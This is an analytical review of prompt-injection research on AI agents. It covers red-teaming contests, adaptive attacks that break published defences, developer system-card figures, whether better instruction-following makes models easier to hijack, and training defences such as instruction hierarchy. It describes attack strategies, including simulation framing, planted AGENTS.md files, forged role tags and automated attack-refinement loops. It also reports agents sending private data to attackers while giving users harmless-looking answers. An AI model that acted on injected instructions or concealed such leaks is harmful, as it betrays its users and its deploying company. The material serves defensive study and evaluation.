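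An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore does best to develop the attack against the most resistant model available. Part of the effect may come from participants adapting attacks that had succeeded on one model for use on the next. But the 2025 challenge had found the same asymmetry with different models.

Some attacks also worked across different tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by a single participant, presented the situation as a simulation and succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful general strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in only 4.3% of attempts, not much above the contest average. Skill in applying a technique evidently matters more than knowing which technique is best.

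#### How far to trust the rates

Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, which deserves some suspicion, but the design protected fairly well against bias. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and shuffled them for each person. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the success rate of attacks on a model showed no clear relation to its number of attackers.

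Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed. A stranger emailing the user would have to guess both. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen an agent's input.

However, "upper bound" is too strong in one respect, because the rate averages over everyone who entered. A small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so an expert's rate would be higher. The contest also gave each attack a single turn, so nobody could manipulate an agent over several messages, as EPFL's automated attacker STING does. The rates are best for comparing models under the same conditions and are a poor guide to how often a particular criminal would succeed against a particular company's agent.

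### What stays fixed in these tests

Participants in the Arena could change only the attacker's text. In the tool scenarios, the tools' replies came from a prepared script or from a language model simulating the tool. There was no actual mail program, so nobody could have broken in through a bug in one.

This makes the scores comparable. It is close to the swap test, and the results estimate how the attacker's chance of success depends on the model. For the same reason, a low score is not evidence about attacks on the machine, such as those on Langflow servers.

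When an attack targets both the machine and the model, the Arena score covers only the step that depends on persuading the model, and sometimes not even that step. The Arena's scenarios delivered the hostile text as outside data, in a tool's output, a file or a web page. A model could do very well in the Arena and still follow a planted AGENTS.md file, because the harness presents that file as the user's own project notes.

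### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark such as the one from the 2025 challenge is a fixed list of attacks. It takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same attacks, but developers can train against similar attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

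The researchers' automated methods all ran the same loop. The attacking program proposed some texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and revised the promising ones. In one version, a language model did the revising, using a record of what had worked so far. The researchers gave the program plenty of computing power because they reasoned that a defence offers little protection if it can be broken in a day on rented computers.

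Some of the results for agents, as the share of scenarios in which this search eventually found a working attack:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
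| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, failed in every case the researchers tried.

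People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was solved by at least one participant. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favors people slightly, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any one of the hundreds of participants broke it.

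The researchers come close to calling some of these defences worthless, which is fair for a defence that is supposed to stop every determined attacker. The defences look better when judged by how often individual submissions succeeded, which the contest also recorded. With MELON switched on, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4% of submissions, though on one setting of GPT-5 it rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. On several models, participants succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it, probably more because of who tried which challenge than because the defence did any harm.

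A defence can therefore fail in every scenario and still make an attacker work much harder. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one layer among several because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

### What developers report about newer models

AI developers publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards contain the most detailed figures on prompt injection, and they show how much a score depends on the attacker.

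Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark that Gray Swan had built from the Arena, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, they succeeded 0.5% and 5.5% of the time. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest success rate for attackers with 15 attempts, at 16.5%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

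Gray Swan later enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version, Anthropic reports an attack success rate for Opus 5 of 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% within 15, more than twice its earlier score. Anthropic's newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.1% and 1.0%. The strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%.

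The gap between Claude and its competitors is too wide to be sampling error, though the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, and tested the others through their public services, which may have had such protections. If anything, this difference favours the competitors. The exact figure for Fable 5.1 is less certain because it is based on five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs.

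#### From 0.56% to 91%

The benchmark is a fixed list, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The Opus 5 card reports a success rate of 0.56% per attempt with the model's reasoning switched on. The Fable 5.1 card reports a rate of 2.68% for the same attacker against Opus 5, and 90.93% for a stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

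| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Probes are detectors that inspect a tool's reply for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four fifths. Even so, Shade found at least one working attack in each of the 40 scenarios.

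Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker wouldn't know the victim's situation so well, and repeated failures could give them away. That argument is reasonable for an unusual in-house agent but less reassuring for a popular coding agent, which anyone can install and attack in private on a typical project for as long as they like. An attacker who prepares that way still can't see the victim's conversation, so their chances should lie between the benchmark's fraction of a percent and Shade's 91%. Public testing hasn't narrowed that very wide range much.

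These tests also no longer measure a single model. Fable and Opus 5 come with classifiers that detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5.1's score of 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses in that test because the earlier Shade attacks triggered the classifier so often.

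With the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 took over about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1 was actually against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is very robust, though the classifier may have passed the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones. A test with the classifier switched off would show whether Fable 5.1 is as robust as it appears. The combined figure is the relevant one for users, because they get the fallback too. The classifier is meant to prevent help with hacking, but it has made the product itself easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

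The Fable 5.1 card also corrects earlier results, because Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had left reasoning on in some tests labelled as running without it. For Opus 5 without reasoning, the failure rate in the computer-use test rose from 0.39% of attempts to 3.57%, though the corrected figure also includes fallbacks. Small rates are easy to get wrong by a factor of ten, and outsiders would have had trouble spotting this error.

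#### The browser results

Anthropic's own browser test produced the most encouraging results. With safeguards switched off, professional red-teamers' attacks worked in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% on Opus 5. With auto mode, a safeguard that combines the probes with a check on dangerous tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of the 129 scenarios.

The result is good, but it doesn't establish what The Decoder's title suggested, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. The way the attacks were developed is a bigger worry. In a later version of the test, with 110 scenarios, the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and then replayed them on newer models. Auto mode again stopped everything aimed at Fable 5.1. That is evidence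 that it stops attacks designed for an older model, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also passed tests of that kind. A fairer test would let the attackers develop their attacks against auto mode itself.

Anthropic has since released two more models, so the figures above describe the previous generation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model does as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

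#### Other companies

Buyers can compare Anthropic's models with one another in some detail but have much less data on other developers' models. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed what the large developers had published by spring 2026. Only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from an internal test of known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta reported results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

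On the one benchmark that covers several companies, Anthropic's model does better than the others by a wide margin. But because Anthropic has published a figure of 91% against its own model, a careless reader could conclude that the model is worse than one whose developer published nothing.

### What repeated attempts add

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

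1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 on the first version of the benchmark, p was 0.2%. At least one of fifteen attempts should then succeed 1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0% of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The formula also overestimates the rate for other models. The last two rows below come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

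| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains only part of the gap for Opus 5. The 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but even 0.15% would give 2.2%. Rounding doesn't explain the larger gaps further down.

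The most likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack succeeds 6% of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. At least one of 15 attempts succeeds 1 − 0.94^15 = 60% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, so the overall average is 2.0%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both of the measured rates for Opus 5. Whenever difficulty varies like this, the formula overestimates the success rate for repeated attempts, because extra attempts don't help in scenarios where the attack never works. Near-copies of the same attack have a similar effect, since if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

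In the computer-use test, Anthropic reports that Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and succeeded in 0.54% of them. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally difficult, Shade should have broken about nine scenarios. Instead, all of its roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where it succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Fable 5.1's failures on the enlarged benchmark were also concentrated in one area, computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other tools.

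The average therefore describes the risk of few users. Most users in such a test would be safer than it suggests, and a few would be at serious risk from a persistent attacker. A company that deploys an agent needs to know whether its own use resembles the weak scenario, and it can find out only by testing that use. The finding also helps developers, because fixing one weak scenario could remove most of the measured risk.

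An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the fifteenth attempt is no better than the first. The table's attacks were fixed, so they could not improve in this way. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them until it got through. VentureBeat describes something similar for jailbreaks, where the testing company Promptfoo raised its success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using conversations of several turns.

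An attacker can also test attacks in private, so that the victim doesn't see the failures. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked once, at least half worked again on the same Claude or GPT model. A text tested this way could therefore have a success rate closer to 50% than to the 0.5% per attempt measured against Opus 4.5. However, the replays used exactly the same conversation as the original attack, and a real victim's conversation might not be similar enough for the attack to work again.

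## Does better instruction-following make a model easier to persuade?

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan's 2026 contest, attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the most resistant. One explanation of what makes a model vulnerable would be bad news for developers, because it turns the weakness into a by-product of a skill they want to improve:

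1. Injected instructions work because models follow instructions.
2. Training makes models better at following instructions in general, whoever wrote them.
3. So a model that follows instructions better is easier to hijack.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that a perfect instruction-follower would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. They add that more capable models call tools more reliably, accept longer inputs in which an attacker can place text, and reason well enough to complete multi-step attacks.

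Their own experiment used one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send private data from the prompt to the attacker's server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs on harmless pages, so the injected text caused the leaks.

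The set-up deliberately favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the prompt and the system prompt did little more than explain how to call tools. Lan and colleagues only conjecture that better models would do worse, and they concede that larger models may resist some of these attacks. Part of the conjecture is supported by their finding that attacks needing a single request succeeded in about 99% of runs, while those needing several in sequence succeeded in about 77%. A more capable model would presumably lose track of the sequence less often and so finish more attacks, but this result doesn't show whether it would be more likely to agree to start one.

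### Obeying text and serving a principal

"Following instructions" can mean the ability to act on any command in the input, whoever wrote it, or the ability to do what the model's principals want. Principals are the parties whose instructions the model is meant to follow, such as the developer or the user.

Obeying any command and serving one's principals produce the same behaviour when only the user gives instructions, but different behaviour when the input includes a stranger's text. A model that gets better at obeying any command becomes more likely to act on instructions from both its user and strangers. A model that gets better at serving its principals can become more likely to act on its user's instructions while its chance of acting on a stranger's stays low or falls. A test in which every instruction comes from the user measures only how likely the model is to follow its user, so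 a high score is compatible with either improvement.

Lan and colleagues imagine a perfect follower that obeys text. A model that perfectly served its user would instead summarise the web page and leave the private data alone, because nobody who asks for a summary wants their data sent to a stranger.

But users seldom say so. The agent in *Silent Egress* often wrote the summary and also sent the data, so it literally obeyed both the user and the attacker. To resist the attack, it would have had to infer a wish the user had never stated. To serve a principal, an agent therefore needs some understanding of what people want, as well as a way to tell who is speaking.

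An injected instruction works only on a model that can follow instructions. That doesn't mean a model that follows them better is easier to persuade. A person must be able to read to fall for a fraudulent letter, but reading more fluently doesn't make anyone more gullible. The point about injected instructions also doesn't cover attacks that rely on false facts, such as a fake invoice.

The claim about training is the weaker one. If every instruction in the training examples comes from the user, training does little to teach the model to tell a user's commands from a stranger's. But developers can also include examples in which the right response is to ignore a command in a tool's output. Whether *s* rises along with *u* therefore depends on the training, which developers can change.

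Attack success rates are also an imperfect measure of *s*, because a successful attack requires the model both to try what the attacker wants and to succeed at it. Suppose a weak model tries in 60% of cases and succeeds in half of those, for an attack success rate of 30%. A stronger model that tries in only 40% of cases but succeeds in 95% of those has a rate of 38%, even though it is harder to persuade. The attack success rate is the right figure for someone choosing an agent, but it makes capable models look easier to persuade, relative to weaker ones, than they are.

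### Early evidence that larger models did worse

The argument had good support in 2023. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One of the 11 winning entries was a prompt injection task. The prompt contained an instruction to repeat or capitalise sentences, a warning not to follow instructions in them, and several examples. The last sentence the model had to process contained an instruction.

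Results improved with scale until training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then got worse in every series of models. This is probably because the smallest models couldn't do the task, medium-sized ones copied the pattern in the examples, and larger ones began to obey the injected instruction. The worst results at large scale came from series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further to be useful to people. The contest also tested the same companies' models without that training, so the comparison is fairly close to a controlled one.

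The contest measured loss, though, rather than how often the attack worked. Loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct text. If *p* falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model would probably be wrong in both cases. Some of the decline may therefore reflect growing confidence in the same mistake. Anthropic had also trained its assistant models on dialogues, while the test gave them plain text with no tags to mark where the user's part ended.

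The models that did badly were also disobeying their user, who had told them not to follow instructions in the sentences. The result is evidence that larger models of that time were better at obeying whatever command came last, not that serving a principal makes a model easier to hijack.

A follow-up on translation, *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024), found a less regular pattern. Sun and Miceli-Barone asked six families of models to translate questions, some of which began with a line telling the model to answer the question instead. When translating from English into German or French, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT families did best at medium size and much worse at the largest size. But two later OpenAI models of that largest size reversed the decline. They suggest that training on program code, instruction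 training or both may have helped. If instruction training did help, that is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

Results from Meta's models suggest the same. Llama 2 without chat training got worse with size, but most of the decline disappeared when the prompt included one example of a translation. The chat-trained version got worse and then better again as size increased. The scoring was crude, since it only checked whether the output ended in a question mark. Some of the apparent trends came from models that printed blank space or repeated the original question.

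The same study found that models could mistake the text they were translating for a request even without an attack. When they translated questions into English, 90% to 93% of outputs ended in a question mark, but only 71% to 75% did when they translated from English. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model knows best. The model's ability to follow instructions seems to be triggered by text that nobody intended as an instruction.

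Neither study separately measured how well the models followed their users. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) directly compared instruction-following with resistance to prompt injection in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They asked eight models to answer questions from search results and added a different question at the end of the results. They measured instruction-following by each model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models carry out general requests from users.

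Claude 2 and Zephyr 7B had similar AlpacaEval scores, 91.4% and 90.6%, but Claude 2 was among the most robust models and Zephyr 7B was the least robust. Llama 2 70B Chat had the highest score, 92.7%, but was no more robust than some much smaller models. Models with almost the same *u* could thus have very different values of *s*. This is a direct counterexample to the argument, although the models are old and the injected questions were harmless.

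Li and colleagues also found that the three most robust models lost the most accuracy when a phrase was added telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This seems to favour the argument, and they suggest that a model that understands the prompt better is more open to such phrases. But the weakest models were already answering the wrong question much of the time, so they had less accuracy to lose, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the result.

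### Capability and robustness in 2026

Recent studies have mostly compared robustness with general capability, which is only a rough proxy for instruction-following. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success on the Arena's 13 models with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, whereas the argument predicts a positive correlation.

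That correlation would explain only about a tenth of the variation between models, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data also fit a modest positive relationship. But they make it unlikely that capability is the main reason models are vulnerable.

The model's developer seems to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. More capable models were more robust within the Claude 4.5 family, and the same was true of two Amazon models. When the researchers replayed successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because some of the replayed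 attacks had already worked on it.

Newer and more capable Claude models have often been more robust, but the pattern is less consistent among later models. Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's fixed list of attacks better than Opus 4.8 did, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. Against the stronger version of Shade, the automated attacker, Opus 5 did much worse than Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable class. However, an older model may have answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5.

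#### INFUSE

The best recent evidence for the argument comes from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* gave 19 models tasks such as fixing programs and setting up servers. It planted 56 attacks in material such as files, settings and terminal output, and recorded 26,220 attacked runs without defences. For each run, a language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for concrete results, such as a stolen file.

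| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Runs compromised, according to the judge | Runs compromised, according to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-5 Nano, and attacks compromised it about three times as often. In the records of its runs, GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as steps the task required, carried them out, and then finished the user's work as well, which may explain the difference. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. This behavior closely matches the obliging model that Lan and colleagues describe.

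But GPT-5.4 completed just as many tasks as GPT-5 when there was no attack, and the judge found it compromised less than half as often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also completed the same share and was compromised more often than either. Completing a user's task is a better measure of *u* than a science exam. Across the 18 models with both figures, its correlation with the judge's attack rate is only about 0.07.

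Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation covers 16 models and excludes GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest in the study, so it is weak evidence about the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so its low rate isn't evidence of robustness.

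The two scoring methods also suggest that a model can try to do what an attacker wants and fail. The judge found Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, compromised in 29.9% of runs, slightly more often than GPT-5. The program found concrete results in only 16.2% of Llama's runs, compared with 25.8% of GPT-5's. Llama may have been just as easy to persuade but worse at doing what the attacker wanted. However, the two methods don't measure quite the same thing, since the program flagged GPT-5.4 more often than the judge did.

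Taking more steps does not seem to explain why a capable agent might be compromised more often. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But if longer runs were the cause, a given model's longer runs should also be compromised more often, and within models the correlation was about zero.

All these rates come from one simple harness. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 102 of 456 worked again. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the most robust models in the original test, was compromised in 28% of its replays in Claude Code, compared with 19% for GPT-4o mini, one of the least robust. The samples were small, but the ranking of models may well depend on the harness.

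#### Bad information without an attacker

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a related study, tested mistakes instead of attacks. It gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then removed information the models needed, added irrelevant information or introduced errors. Each change affected one source of information, such as the user's request or a tool's description.

Every model's score fell, by an average of 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ by one point on the capability index the researchers used, yet Pro's score fell 4.4% on the first benchmark and Flash's fell 46.6%.

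This is more relevant to false facts than to injected instructions. The researchers examined 30 runs in which Flash failed a task it had completed without the changes. In 27 of them, it never flagged a possible problem. An attacker who introduced the same errors on purpose could expect much the same response, and how readily the model follows strangers' instructions would make little difference.

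Following instructions closely may still have done some harm, because a model that does so will also follow the errors in its principal's procedures. On the first benchmark, the most damaging changes were to the written procedures that told the agent how to do its work.

### The same ability can help or hurt

A model that follows instructions better should also be better at following an instruction to ignore injected text. The effect of this ability should therefore depend on the developer's instructions, and one study found this pattern. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four tasks, including translation and summarising. It used developer instructions at six levels of strength, from a prompt with little structure to one that repeated the task after the untrusted text and included an explicit safety rule.

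Their robustness score is 1 minus the average predicted chance that an injection succeeds, so higher is better. The predictions come from a classifier that looks at how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the untrusted text. They tracked the real attack rates almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.99. For three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the scores were:

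| Model | Weakest instructions | Strongest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.420 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.355 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.206 | 0.837 |

The largest model was the easiest to hijack when its instructions were weak, as the argument predicts, but the hardest when they were strong. Qin and colleagues think the same instruction-following ability explains both results. A capable model acts on commands in the data when the developer leaves the boundary vague, but is better at respecting the boundary when the developer states it clearly.

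That explanation also helps with the older results. The difficulty in *Silent Egress* was that the user never stated a wish to keep the data private, and a strong template states such wishes. But it doesn't fully explain why larger models did worse on the Inverse Scaling task, which included an explicit warning. Those models were older, and the warning came before the sentences and was not repeated after them. Size is also only a stand-in for instruction-following in the Qwen3 results, and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, was the most robust of the six under weak instructions and still fairly robust under strong ones.

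Nguyen and colleagues also tested explicit warnings, on tasks and attacks chosen because models were especially vulnerable to them. Telling five models not to follow injected instructions cut the average attack rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The largest drop, 68.6 percentage points, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had been the easiest to hijack in the full benchmark. Evidently, a model that readily follows injected instructions can also follow a warning against them. In *Silent Egress*, a similar warning only reduced the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 100% to 67%.

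These results come from attacks that nobody had revised to overcome the warning. Qin and colleagues used access to Qwen3 8B's internals to optimise attacks against it under medium-strength instructions. With no further defence in place, this raised the success rate from 10% to at least 90%, so an attacker with that access doesn't need the developer's instructions to be vague.

### Whose malicious instructions?

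Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions, but this probably doesn't support the argument. Malicious instructions can come from the user, the company that deploys the model, or text written by a stranger, and only a greater tendency to follow the stranger's would make the model easier to hijack in the sense that matters here. That tendency should worsen the results of the injection tests, which got no worse. The increase therefore more likely involves instructions from users or the deploying company, which would make it a problem of misuse.

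In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agent safety, especially in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic also lists a few minor regressions, including one in "harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". A system prompt comes from whoever deploys the model, who is a principal. So *s* appears to have fallen while the model became slightly more willing to obey a principal with bad intentions. If following instructions were a single ability, the two should have moved together.

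The regression also points to a drawback of serving principals well. An attacker who can pass as a principal gains more when the model follows its principals reliably. In the AGENTS.md attack, for example, a model that follows its user's project notes will probably follow the planted file too. Forged role tags and altered system prompts work similarly. Serving principals better should therefore reduce attacks that arrive openly as outside text, but it could make attacks that capture a trusted channel more effective.

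### An experiment that could separate the two abilities

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in several ways. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano differ in size as well as in how well they follow instructions, and models from different companies also differ in their data and safety training. A correlation across such models can't show which difference affects how easily they are persuaded. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 of models with and without further training come closer to isolating the effect of instruction-following, but that training often had several aims.

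A better experiment would start from one base model and vary only the instruction training. One group of copies would train on examples in which every instruction comes from the user. A second group would train on the same requests, but with stray commands added to the documents and tool results. The example responses for this group would be good ones that ignore those commands. The researchers would save copies at several stages of training, so that each group included models that follow instructions poorly and models that follow them well.

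Every copy would then face the same attacks in the same harness, including some of a kind that was absent from the training. The researchers would need to record:

- how well the copy follows its user when nobody attacks (*u*)
- how often it tries to do what the attacker wants (*s*), and how often it manages to
- whether it still follows a document's instructions when the user asks it to
- how it responds when the attacker's text arrives in a trusted position, such as the user's project notes

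The test of legitimate instructions matters because a model that ignored every command in a document would look robust but couldn't follow a recipe or an installation guide. Counting attempts separately would keep a model that tries to carry out an attack but fails from passing as resistant. The researchers should also let attackers revise their texts against each copy, since a model can learn to resist only familiar attacks.

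If *s* rose with *u* in both groups, the argument would be right about instruction training in general, and developers would have to trade some usefulness for safety. If *s* rose only in the group that had never seen a stray command, the trade-off would come from the choice of training examples. The results so far make the second outcome seem more likely to me, because models that serve their users about equally well differ widely in how often they obey stray commands. Someone who had read only the 2023 studies might expect the first outcome.

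## What training the model can and cannot prevent

In most methods of training a model against prompt injection, developers give the model inputs in which a stranger's instruction competes with the user's, and adjust the model until it serves the user. The methods differ in who writes the stranger's instructions and in what counts as a good response. These choices affect how well the model resists attacks and how much useful work it still does.

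### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything a tool returned. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples where these levels agreed and examples where they conflicted.

To teach the model to follow instructions that agree with each other, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of priority. They then trained the model to write the same poem it would have written for the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. In the web-browsing examples, another model wrote instructions into the search results, and the correct answer was the one the model would have given without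 them.

The trained model resisted attacks up to 63% better than a similar model trained without these examples. It also did up to 34% better on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. But it wrongly refused more often on two tests designed to provoke wrong refusals, for example with innocent questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

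OpenAI also trained the instruction hierarchy into gpt-oss-20b, an open model released in 2025. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks hijacked the model in 47% of attempts on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks. A program that kept revising its attacks succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks. These figures show how vulnerable the model remained after training, but not how much the training helped, because nobody tested a copy without the hierarchy.

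In *IH-Challenge*, published in March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini against an opponent. They gave it simple rules from a high-ranked source, such as always including the word "kiwi", that a short program could check. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5 mini break the rule, tried them out and revised them. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded GPT-5 mini whenever it kept the rule. The opponent always faced the latest version of GPT-5 mini, so its attacks had to get harder as training went on.

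Paid red-teamers who could revise their attacks succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model. The assignments used the same types of rule as the training, so the result probably overstates the improvement. The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal list, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. When the researchers trained an attacker specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose.

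The trained model kept its scores in science and mathematics but did slightly worse in chat, where it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

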